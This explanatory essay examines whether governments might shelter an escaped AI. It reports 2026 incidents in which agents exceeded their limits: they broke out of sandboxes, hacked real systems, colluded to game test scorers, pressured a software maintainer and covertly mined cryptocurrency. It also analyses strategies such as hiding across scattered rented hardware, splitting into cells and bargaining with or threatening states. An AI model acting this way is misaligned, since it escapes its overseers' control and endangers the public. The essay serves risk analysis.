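# States That Shelter or Ally With an Escaped AI, and Whether a Collective Response Would Survive It

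## What does it mean for a state to shelter an escaped AI?

An escaped AI is an AI system that runs on computers its developer does not control and acts against the developer's wishes. A state shelters such a system when its government knows the system is running on the state's territory or computers and either protects it or leaves it alone. There is no known case of this. The idea comes from writing on the risks of advanced AI, where Carl Shulman, among others, has described a bargain in which the AI offers a government scientific, economic or military help in return for hardware, electricity and protection. If one government accepted, the AI might survive even if all the others agreed to shut it down.

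### Two kinds of escape

People use the word "escape" for two different events. In the more serious one, somebody, or the model itself, copies the model's weights to outside machines. The weights are a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. The developer cannot shut down the copy, because it no longer depends on anything the developer owns.

In the other kind of escape, the weights stay where they are and an agent gets out. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, that works through a task by itself. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. An agent that gets out of the sandbox can break into computers on another continent while the model controlling it still runs on the developer's chips. Stopping the model also stops the agent, though the files and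 accounts it has created elsewhere may remain.

An AI has escaped in the full sense only if a copy of it is running on outside machines. Most of the 2026 news on the subject was about agents rather than such copies.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI gave the chronology in a technical report that August. From 8 July, the agents reached the public internet through flaws in an internal store of software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, running code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

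METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, then examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had traded messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its running page about such cases, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models.

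The disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 runs and found that Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, first in April. Claude did not have to break out, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that they were offline. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out of the test machines or deliberately try to escape.

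The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI notes that this was not a sandbox escape either, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

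Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by then, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Neither figure is a count of escapes. On 20 October, about 40 agents run by Trajectory Labs, a research company, probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research institute, for administrators' credentials. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian retelling, the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

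The newest disclosure by a developer dates from 18 November. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

In the cases with detailed accounts, the agents were trying to finish a task people had set them, and they worked from machines that a company or an institute could switch off. Nobody has reported a government protecting them, though governments have been involved in other ways. An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, and in November California sued OpenAI, with the state's attorney general describing the company's July breach as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the attorney general's allegation.

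The record shows that current AI systems can get past barriers and cooperate while doing so. It contains little evidence on whether a model could keep running for long outside its developer's hardware, and none on how a government would treat one that did.

### Why an escaped AI needs a country

A copy of an AI's weights does nothing until chips run it. Those chips are in a building, draw power from a grid and are subject to some country's law. An AI can spread its copies over many countries, but it has to run in at least one, and each government can enter a building and cut its power only within its own borders.

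The hardware an escaped AI rents also exposes it, at least to the provider. In Ånestrand's *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario about AI systems that copy themselves across rented computers, a cloud provider notices several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for unusually large amounts of computing and memory, and works out that the customer is a highly capable AI. The provider, or an employee acting alone, copies the weights and sells access to them rather than call the authorities, who would probably confiscate the model and pay nothing. The profit motive is ordinary, and a finance ministry could have it as easily as a data-centre manager.

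Containment means stopping an escaped AI from running, copying itself, gaining resources or acting on the world. It starts with finding the machines, and the record from 2026 is discouraging. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. On 15 October, the Indian government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, announced that models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that none of those organisations had detected the intrusions and that they learned of them from the AI companies. A large model running day and night on someone's chips would leave a much bigger trace than these intrusions did, because it would show up in rental and electricity bills. This is why the governments in Ånestrand's story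 build systems to monitor computing and make cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

Whoever controls the machines can shut an AI down quickly. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the company's 18 November statement by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Neither method would stop a copy in a foreign data centre, where the owner or the owner's government would have to act.

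Cutting the network connection may not contain an AI whose owner won't cooperate. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past the company's network isolation through a fault in its DNS settings (DNS is the internet's address book), and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 also reports. One of AISI's agents used Tor, an anonymity network, to get round restrictions on a code-sharing site. Each network had a single operator with every reason to keep the agent in. A coalition would find it harder to isolate a country whose government wanted the AI connected, and the coalition's own citizens and companies use the same cables.

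Governments would also have to refuse to trade with the AI and stop their citizens from doing so, because an AI that can earn money can rent machines. One of Anthropic's incidents shows that refusals by many sellers can delay an AI, but that one willing provider can be enough for it to get around them. To publish a booby-trapped software package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to buy a number and failed at each. Then it found a free email provider that did not ask for one.

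### Five ways a state can become the host

"Shelter" covers situations that differ in what the government knows and wants. Five are worth distinguishing, because a measure that works against one may be useless against another.

In active sponsorship, a government knowingly supplies and protects the AI in return for benefits. The closest example in the published scenarios is a class of AI that makes up a fifth of all uncontrolled systems in Ånestrand's imagined November 2026. Governments fund these systems and send them out to spread propaganda, spy and attack infrastructure, partly because an attack by an uncontrolled AI is hard to trace to a government. The fit is imperfect because these governments launch the systems themselves rather than take in an escaped one, but they do exchange resources for services, which is what defines sponsorship.

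Toleration requires much less of a government, which knows that the AI is there and chooses not to act. In the same story, many countries make it a crime to pay or assist uncontrolled AIs, but some do not and welcome the additional labour. These countries sign no agreement with the AIs and supply them with nothing, but toleration may be enough for an AI that has its own income.

A government can also host an escaped AI without knowing it. AISI, a British government institute, was in roughly this position for three days in July, when agents harassed strangers from its research machines without its knowledge. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a looser parallel, in which agents left messages for one another on the wiki and OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. No model ran on the wiki, but the case shows that an AI can use an outsider's server while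 the people who know about it are in another country. Once somebody tells the government, it either acts, as AISI did within the hour, or becomes a tolerant host. A government that wanted the AI to stay would therefore have good reason to keep claiming ignorance, and other states would have trouble proving that it knew.

A state may also seize the AI, believing it can control what the developer could not. In Ånestrand's story, China steals Agent-2, the leading American model, in February 2027. The United States responds by letting its own copies work autonomously in cyberwarfare, and within a month of that deployment the weights have leaked to anyone with the hardware to run them. Both governments had treated the model as a weapon they could control. Another published story, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, has an AI called U3 that gives itself to spies. This raises the possibility that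 a successful theft is what the AI wanted, in which case the state would be helping it without thinking of itself as sheltering anything.

In the last case, the developer's own government refuses to shut down an escaped system because the system is too valuable. Clear examples are hard to find, even in fiction. Suppose a model has copied itself into data centres that also run a defence ministry's cyber operations, and officials fear falling behind a rival if they turn the model off. They might well decide to leave it running.

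Something similar happened at OpenAI on a far smaller scale. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package store, so they took the store offline and fixed the problems they could see. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how the agents were communicating, so this was not an informed decision to tolerate an escape, but it does show how easily useful work can continue after a warning.

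What a government could order is also unsettled. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a page from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that in August members of the US Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A refusal at home would be the most damaging of the five for any coalition, because other countries would expect those with the leading developers to organise the response.

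### How the published scenarios treat states

Several writers have written fiction about how an escape might go. Each writer chooses how capable the AI is and how fast it improves, then works out what follows, so an ending is not evidence about what real governments would do. The stories are useful for showing which assumptions their endings depend on.

Ånestrand's scenario begins with weak systems. A capable model becomes freely available in mid-2026, people set copies loose, and by November about 100,000 are running. Seven in ten only earn money, and 3 percent pursue destructive goals. They are about as good at hacking as human professionals and can improve themselves only through some retraining and better tools. November 2026 has now come, and the incident reports describe nothing like this, which is stronger evidence against the scenario's timetable than against its reasoning.

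In that world, governments treat escaped AIs much as they treat crime or migrant labour. They go after the most harmful ones first, because eliminating them all would mean closing most data centres, which no economy could bear. American and Chinese AIs each help their own country's allies and partners.

Then Agent-4, a far stronger system, escapes. Constant AI-made crises have already built political will, and the new threat pushes the United States and China into real cooperation. The story ends with a negotiated settlement in which two politically balanced halves of the world expand into the solar system, with superintelligent AI overseeing the treaty. On Ånestrand's assumptions, then, states defect while the AI looks like cheap labour and cooperate once it looks like a rival. Whether they would cooperate in time depends on how quickly the strong system follows the weak ones.

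Gwern's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World" is much bleaker about cooperation. An escaped AI called Clippy takes over a billion devices, and the authorities try to lock down the internet. The lockdown knocks out the companies that obey it and sets off a global recession, while many separate networks keep running. Some governments denounce the lockdown as a Western provocation and an act of war. They distrust whoever is asking them to disconnect, and this undermines containment as much as a deal with the AI would, though none of them has made one. This seems the more realistic worry of the two, since it doesn't require any government to believe an AI's promises.

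Only *Scale Was All We Needed, At First* comes close to an open negotiation. In it, an AI called ALICE escapes from DeepMind and within days contacts the American president with demands, perhaps for computing power, money and materials for robots. ALICE approaches the most powerful government available, whereas people who worry about havens usually picture a small or isolated state.

Much of the disagreement between these stories comes from differences in how strong the AI is when it escapes. Clippy wipes out humanity within a month and doesn't need a patron. Ånestrand's early money-making AIs are too weak to be worth a diplomatic quarrel, and a government can profit from them simply by not acting against them. The kind of bargain Shulman describes makes sense for an AI of intermediate strength, which can offer a government something unavailable elsewhere but can't keep itself running without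 help.

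## What could a state give an AI that hiding could not?

An escaped AI strong enough to interest a government might manage without one. It could rent chips with stolen money, spread its copies over many small sites and keep moving. METR examined this route in November 2024 and found no decisive barrier to an AI growing on illicit income and scattered hardware, although its researchers disagreed on whether weak agents would ever reach a dangerous scale. Their disagreement bears on how much a haven is worth, because one government's offer of shelter would change little for an AI that could grow just as well in hiding.

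### Growing in hiding

Nobody keeps a register of all the world's AI chips. Shops sell gaming cards over the counter, and some providers rent eight-chip servers with little or no proof of identity. An AI with money could pay people to buy hardware, order more through sham start-ups, and rent space in small data centres whose owners ask few questions. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, the AI could look for a country that hadn't. It could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells that share no accounts or machines, so police who closed one might not find the others. Governments have struggled to eliminate hacker networks and insurgencies that work this way.

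Even a very large model doesn't strictly need a purpose-built cluster. A model with ten trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 10 terabytes. It fits across 20 eight-chip servers if each holds a twentieth of the model and passes its results to the next. A server might need to send 32 kilobytes for every token (a word or part of a word), so a connection of one gigabyte a second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, and if each token uses only a quarter of the parameters, the chips would run at a fifth to a quarter of full speed, which is wasteful but probably workable.

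Hiding limits an AI's growth more than its survival, because every new copy adds rentals and bills that can be traced. Governments may never stop online crime, but they have a better chance of stopping criminals from spending the proceeds on AI chips. If chipmakers also take more care over who gets the newest chips, a hidden AI's share of the world's compute will shrink. Such an AI might survive for years and do little harm, since a competent software engineer can rent servers and keep them running, but threatening a government takes much rarer skills.

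Agents have become far more capable since METR wrote, and hundreds of them cooperated in the July attack on Hugging Face. They have been less successful at earning money. Anthropic's Mythos 5 couldn't get enough for a phone number. One agent did get chips without paying for them. *The Fugitive Model*, by Global Drafts, recounts how ROME, a model that Alibaba was training, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the company's chips to mining cryptocurrency, though its instructions mentioned neither. The theft worked for a time inside Alibaba's own network, until a firewall alert exposed it and the security team had to call in the AI researchers.

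METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an earlier stage, the risk that agents working inside AI companies start running without permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* highlights its finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on the hardest test tasks. That finding makes unauthorised behaviour more plausible, but none of these agents had to fund itself for long, and the 2024 disagreement was about what would happen if one did.

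### Why a hidden AI grows slowly

Turchin's *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* gives the clearest reason to think hiding isn't enough. An escaped AI has to stay out of sight, improve itself to keep ahead of other AIs, and gather money, allies, compute and robots. Large training runs and gathering resources would both make it easier to detect, and gathering resources would also take effort away from self-improvement. Turchin calls the three tasks mutually exclusive, which goes too far, since he also grants that an AI could plan a separate period for each. The conflict still slows the AI down, while its competitors train new models in the open on as much compute as they can buy.

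One reader objected that secret training is easy, because the public knows nothing about the training runs of AI companies such as SSI and Thinking Machines. Turchin conceded the point but replied that whoever provides their data centres presumably knows who the customers are. His reply seems right, and it means an escaped AI would have to win over its supplier. A company can keep its work from the public as long as its supplier is discreet, but a supplier that kept quiet about an escaped AI could get into serious trouble, unless it was the government or had the government's permission.

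Turchin's candidate for the AI's partner is a billionaire who owns an AI company, and the AI pretends to be loyal and never escapes. Extending the argument to governments is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a government can do most of what the billionaire can and also gives orders to the police. However, an AI in a haven would still face a stronger competitor in any disloyal AI that, like Turchin's, had stayed with its developer, where the best clusters are.

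Outsiders can find some large clusters. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes how the institute locates them using satellite images, building permits, company statements and sometimes drones or thermal cameras. Epoch can estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. The method is aimed at sites that will draw roughly 100 MW or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and Epoch warns that smaller sites are harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it had mapped by September 2026 held about 44 percent of the world's AI compute, so more than half was outside the mapped sites.

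Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not which model is running there. Large facilities often serve several users, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that many of these users are elsewhere. A host government wouldn't need to hide the building, because it could call it a national research centre and refuse to let anyone inspect the workloads, as many governments would even if the facility were innocent.

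### What a government adds

Most obviously, a state could give an AI a large number of chips in one place, with reliable power, for years. A hidden AI could lose a rented server whenever the provider looked closely at the account. A government could assign it part of a national supercomputer and give that facility priority for electricity during a shortage. Training would benefit most, because it works best when thousands of chips constantly exchange results over fast local connections.

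New chips are harder for a government to promise. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins write in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that the American company Nvidia leads in chip design, Taiwan's TSMC dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of machines essential to the most advanced chips. Almost any host would therefore have to import its chips. It could buy them in the name of a university or a health ministry, which would be a much better cover than a sham start-up, but only until sellers grew suspicious. After that, it would have only the chips it already owned and any it could smuggle in. China is the main exception, but a limited one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

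An AI also needs people, if only to replace chips that fail. If it wanted robots, laboratories or new power stations, it would need factories and a workforce that could operate openly for years. It might hire individuals over the internet for small jobs without telling them who was paying. Running a factory that way is much harder, because a factory has neighbours, inspectors and suppliers, all of whom a government can satisfy.

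A state could also protect an AI. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call control over territory the most enforceable kind of jurisdiction, and one that every state has, however small. They discuss how governments could use it to regulate AI, for instance by requiring an audit before training starts. A government can use the same power to keep outside regulators out, and anyone who bombed or raided one of its data centres would be attacking a country. Discovery usually means the end of a copy running in rented server rooms, but in a haven it would start a diplomatic dispute, during which the AI could keep working.

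Global Drafts adds a legal form of protection. Countries competing for investment might one day let autonomous systems own property, sign contracts and continue to exist as companies do. Shutting one down on a foreign server would then interfere with a property right and cause a diplomatic incident. The article is speculative and says that no state has moved in this direction. Legal status would help an AI that wanted a bank account, though a company with a cooperative human director would give it much the same benefit. It probably wouldn't stop a coalition that feared the AI, and the host state's soldiers would matter more.

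### Ten thousand chips

If an escaped model had one trillion parameters at one byte each, its weights would take up about 1 terabyte. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory (MUFG, *The AI Weekly*, 2026), so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. The weights would just fit, with little room for the working memory the model needs for each task. To give it plenty of room, a government would have to find two servers, or 16 chips, for each copy.

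Ten thousand chips then run 625 copies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, needed 300 MW and cost $7 billion in hardware, or 1.5 kW and $35,000 per chip. At those rates, the 10,000 chips would draw 15 MW, about as much as 12,500 households, and cost $350 million.

A "copy" here means one set of weights in memory, which can work on many tasks at once. So 625 copies could run many thousands of agents, compared with about 1,200 in the Hugging Face incident. Governments already pay for machines of this size. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that belongs to a group of European governments, has 11,912 AI chips, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

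The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the model. With ten trillion parameters, each copy would need about 160 chips, and the same cluster would run 62 copies. If the host stored the smaller model at half a byte per parameter, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat, each copy would fit on one server and the number would double to 1,250.

Ten thousand chips is very little compared with the largest clusters of 2026. Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the processing power of an Nvidia H100. An H200 counts as about one, since it has more memory but the same processors. On 30 November, Epoch AI put the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 150 times the worked example. The world total had passed 15 million by January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch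 AI finds* (2026).

The difference matters for training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. For a trillion parameters and an assumed 20 trillion tokens, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and in practice perhaps 40 percent of that, so 10,000 of them would need almost a year. Colossus 2 could in principle do the same work in two or three days. Models that use only part of their parameters for each token need fewer operations, but the ratio between the two sites stays the same. The host's chips would be doing nothing else during that year. Instead of Turchin's conflict between hiding and growing, the AI would face one between growing and being useful to its host.

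Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model of exactly this size on 50,000 domestic chips, five times the number in the example. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is plausible. Even if it is true, the leading developers now have far more than 50,000 chips at a single site, and Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A haven with 10,000 chips could keep a stolen model running and improve it modestly, but it could not keep up with the companies building the next model.

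### Which countries have the chips

| Scale | H100-equivalents | Power | Main use to an escaped AI | Who could host it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 16 | 24 kW | Staying in operation | Any country, or a private buyer |
| Worked example | 10,000 | 15 MW | Hundreds of copies at work | Perhaps two dozen countries |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 170 MW | Training, some way behind the leaders | China, Malaysia and a few others |
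| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | Training at the frontier | The United States; China with difficulty |

*The first two power figures include everything on the site. The last two cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent. The final column is an estimate from the evidence below.*

Epoch AI calculates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves 18 percent for all other countries. If they held the same share of January's world total, they had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents between them, enough for 270 clusters like the one in the example.

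The best map of which countries have public cloud AI chips comes from Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford. They checked the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to see which chips customers could rent in each country in October 2023. They called countries with chips good enough for training the "Compute North", those with older chips suited mainly to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with no public cloud AI chips the "Compute Desert". The 2025 update, covered in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found such chips in 33 countries. Twenty-four could offer training and nine could only run models. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

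These counts are a rough guide to which states could host an escaped AI. They show whether a type of chip is available in a country but not how many there are, which the cloud companies keep secret. They also leave out private and government-owned clusters. Russia and Iran had nothing from any of the six companies in 2023, which is consistent with the sanctions on them, but either could have its own machines that the census wouldn't show.

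A government that wanted to keep an escaped AI secret would do better to run it on machines that the state or a local company owned. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. When one of them operates abroad, it has to obey its home government as well as the local one. A state could seize an American company's data centre for the AI, but the US government would hear about it the same day, and the owner would stop supplying parts and software.

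Almost any state can keep an AI alive, including one in the Compute Desert. A terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary disk, so a government with no AI chips could store a copy until it had some. It could also rent compute abroad in its own name. An isolated state, the kind people usually imagine as a haven, can protect an AI and give it a place to start again after everyone else has shut it down, but it can do much less to help the AI grow.

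The middle group is more useful to such an AI, and it includes countries not usually seen as outlaws. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose AI plans depended on getting more compute. Malaysia already has a great deal. Epoch AI puts one site there, DayOne's Nusajaya, at 473 MW, or about 30 times the worked example. A government with a few such sites could give an AI 10,000 chips without building anything, and outsiders would have trouble telling the power those chips used from the rest of the load. There is no sign that any of these governments would want to do this, and most have valuable trade with the United States to lose. But they could actively sponsor an AI on a scale that would make it a serious economic or military asset.

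Only the United States and China could give an escaped AI enough computing power to train at the frontier. Epoch AI (2025) notes that only a few countries have enough electricity for several data centres of a gigawatt each, and most of those lack the chips. China has the electricity but is short of chips. On 6 November, Epoch put the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, an American data centre, and it has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by a third. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. China could pool many sites, but that would take computing power away from its own companies. The United States wouldn't have to pool any, which is one more reason to fear an American refusal to shut down an escaped AI.

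## Why would a government accept the AI's offer, and why would it refuse?

A government with spare chips would still have to want to shelter an escaped AI. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman made the fullest argument that some government might. Patel asked him how AI systems could take power from humans, and one route Shulman described involved a bargain with a state.

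### Shulman's bargain

Shulman first considers countries that are behind in AI while the great powers distrust one another and race to build stronger systems. Such a country can expect its rivals to gain an industrial lead and then a military one, so it would give up a great deal for the newest capabilities. An AI that has escaped with its weights could supply them. It could contact the leaders of an isolated state such as North Korea, or a great power such as China or Russia, and offer technology that would let the country catch up. In return, it would ask for infrastructure and labour to build robots or server farms that the AI would control.

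Shulman thinks the knowledge the AI offers might be worth as much as the planet, but acknowledges that the leaders have no particular reason to trust the AI. The AI therefore includes some things whose value they can check immediately, such as a working break-in to a rival's network, which the government's own hackers could test the same day. The AI also points out that the leading powers will keep advancing whatever this government decides, and that another country or organisation may take the deal.

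He says the AI could threaten governments as well as offer them gifts. An AI with extreme skill in biology could design a pathogen able to kill most people, and governments would then have to treat it as they treat a nuclear power. It could also release a slow disease after developing the cure, and save only those who surrendered. It could threaten individual leaders too, because an AI that had broken into a government's systems might know where a leader was at any moment and could pay people to kill him.

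The threats require a much stronger AI than the gifts do. An AI that could hold the world hostage with a pathogen could force almost anybody to give it a data centre, so it wouldn't have to look for a willing host. A weaker AI would have little to offer except its technology.

Shulman thinks a hostile AI would do better to hide at first than to approach governments openly, because large server farms are easy to find. He expects it to stay hidden, if it can, while people build robots and data centres for it. It would move early only if waiting were too risky, perhaps because people might discover it or a newer model might replace it. An AI that makes a government an offer is therefore probably in a hurry, which should help the government get better terms.

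### Patel's objection

Patel wondered what government would be "stupid enough" to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China and Russia would refuse the offer. He conceded that an AI could avoid the problem by posing as a human group that needed servers, such as the yakuza.

"One might hope that," Shulman replied, and then listed arguments an AI could make. The AI could say that it never elected the officials who claim authority over it. It could also say that it has its own goals but nothing against humanity, and that treating its helpers well would take few of its resources. Shulman called this last claim "not totally unbelievable", which seems fair, since an AI that controlled most of the world's resources could keep a promise to one country with a small share of them. If this government still refused, others might accept. The AI would also negotiate better than any human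 politician and would know its counterpart's secrets. Patel then weakened his own objection with the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades persuaded racist southern politicians that he was their ally, and as president did the opposite of what they expected.

None of this shows that a government would accept. Shulman says that people resist persuasion and that no single tool is sure to work. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover by any route at one in four or one in five, but gave no figure for the bargain. His reply does show that a leader wouldn't have to be stupid to accept, since they could think the deal extremely dangerous and still take it if refusing looked worse.

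### Why the AI's promise is weak

A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side can't bind itself to keep its promise once it has grown stronger. Political scientist James Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* used the idea to explain why states fight wars that both would rather avoid. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and its weakening neighbour would like to believe it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates, so the neighbour may attack while it still can. In Fearon's account, the neighbour fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

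Concessions can create the same problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns cared less about the islands than about what Stalin might demand once he had them. A host government that gives the AI chips runs this risk to an unusual degree, because the chips make the AI stronger and so better able to demand more.

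Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be. Suppose that fighting destroys a fraction d of what the two sides are dividing, and that the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. By fighting now rather than later, the other side gains Δ(1 − d) and loses d. If both care enough about the future, war breaks out when

Δ(1 − d) > d

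If war destroys a fifth of the total, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

Powell was writing about states, but the reasoning also applies here if the host is treated as the declining state and a forced shutdown as war. At the start, the host can cut the AI's power with little loss. Later, a shutdown is harder because the AI has more chips, a role in running the country, and perhaps a copy abroad. If a shutdown would destroy a fifth of what the two share, the host should act before any sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in the AI's chance of surviving the attempt. The AI can make the same calculation, which gives it a reason to hide its growth or act first.

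Even an AI that never attacks could be a bad partner. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a peaceful bargain between humanity and an AI that doesn't care about people. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For people, that may be less than they had before the AI existed, since the AI could take land and energy from them.

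A deal can leave both sides better off than they started only while the AI depends enough on people. If the AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, people need only a third of the resources to live as well as before. If a third is also enough to keep their labour and institutions going, the AI can keep the other two-thirds. It has a reason to leave people their third only while it could produce less than two-thirds of its full output without them.

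A single host would be in a weaker position than humanity as a whole, because the AI may need power stations and technicians for years without needing that particular country's, and it can threaten to move. Mohseni mentions Barnett's opposing argument from 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That may be right, but it would be little help to a government counting on further deliveries of technology.

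### Could the host protect itself?

A cautious government might trade in small steps, handing over a few hundred chips for one piece of technology and a few hundred more for the next. This works as long as the AI needs the next delivery. Fearon illustrates the limits of repetition with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. A cheated partner can usually punish the cheat in a later exchange, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, many of the barriers to a single deal with a misaligned AI probably also apply to repeated deals.

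Small steps are also dangerous. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the state losing territory never fights, because each demand leaves it indifferent between fighting and conceding, and it concedes. A host that handed over chips one rack at a time could lose control in the same way, without a shutdown ever seeming worthwhile. The host would at least have a warning if the AI suddenly acquired a second host.

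The host might ask for a hostage, meaning something it can destroy that the AI would hate to lose. Copies of the AI are poor hostages because, as Shulman points out, training constantly creates and destroys copies, so an AI trained this way probably doesn't care much whether any one of them survives. If the weights exist somewhere else, the host can threaten only the AI's hardware and its time. The AI has strong leverage over the host from the first day, because it can prove to the rest of the world that this government took it in.

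A limit on hardware looks more promising. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its own new strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers once expected a state that had gained territory to allow others compensating gains. An AI might accept a cap of 10,000 chips for the same reason. The cap wouldn't stop its growth, though, since better software would get more out of each chip. The host would also have an incentive to raise the cap, because more chips would bring it more technology.

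The most direct protection is a cut-off switch. In Mohseni's model, even an AI that doesn't need people will accept a deal that keeps them as well off as before if they can destroy a large enough share of its output, which is more than a third in the example above. A switch that stopped all the AI's chips would easily meet this threshold, but one that worked in a single country would not if most of the copies ran elsewhere. The AI could also hack the switch, or make itself so useful to the army that nobody dared to shut it off.

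An off switch creates a second commitment problem, because the government could take the technology and then cut the power. Shulman's AI asks for server farms under its own control, which rules out an off switch. Desperate governments are the most likely to agree to that, and a careful government that insisted on a switch could lose the deal to one of them.

### What could an AI credibly promise?

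Recent work on deals with misaligned AIs assumes a safer situation, in which the developer still holds the AI and pays it to cooperate. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a foundation that would hold money for the AI's own purposes. In return the AI would demonstrate that it was misaligned, reveal security holes and stop sabotaging safety research. The developer could check some of this quickly, but it couldn't check a promise never to attempt a takeover. Most of the money would therefore stay in escrow until people had better tools to judge whether the AI had kept its word, and in the meantime the AI would stand to lose that money if humans lost control.

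A government could copy the arrangement by promising the AI more computing power in ten years if it behaved until then. The AI would have to believe that the government would still exist and would keep its promise. Somebody would also have to judge the AI's conduct, and a state that had fallen behind and wanted the AI for that reason would be poorly equipped to do so.

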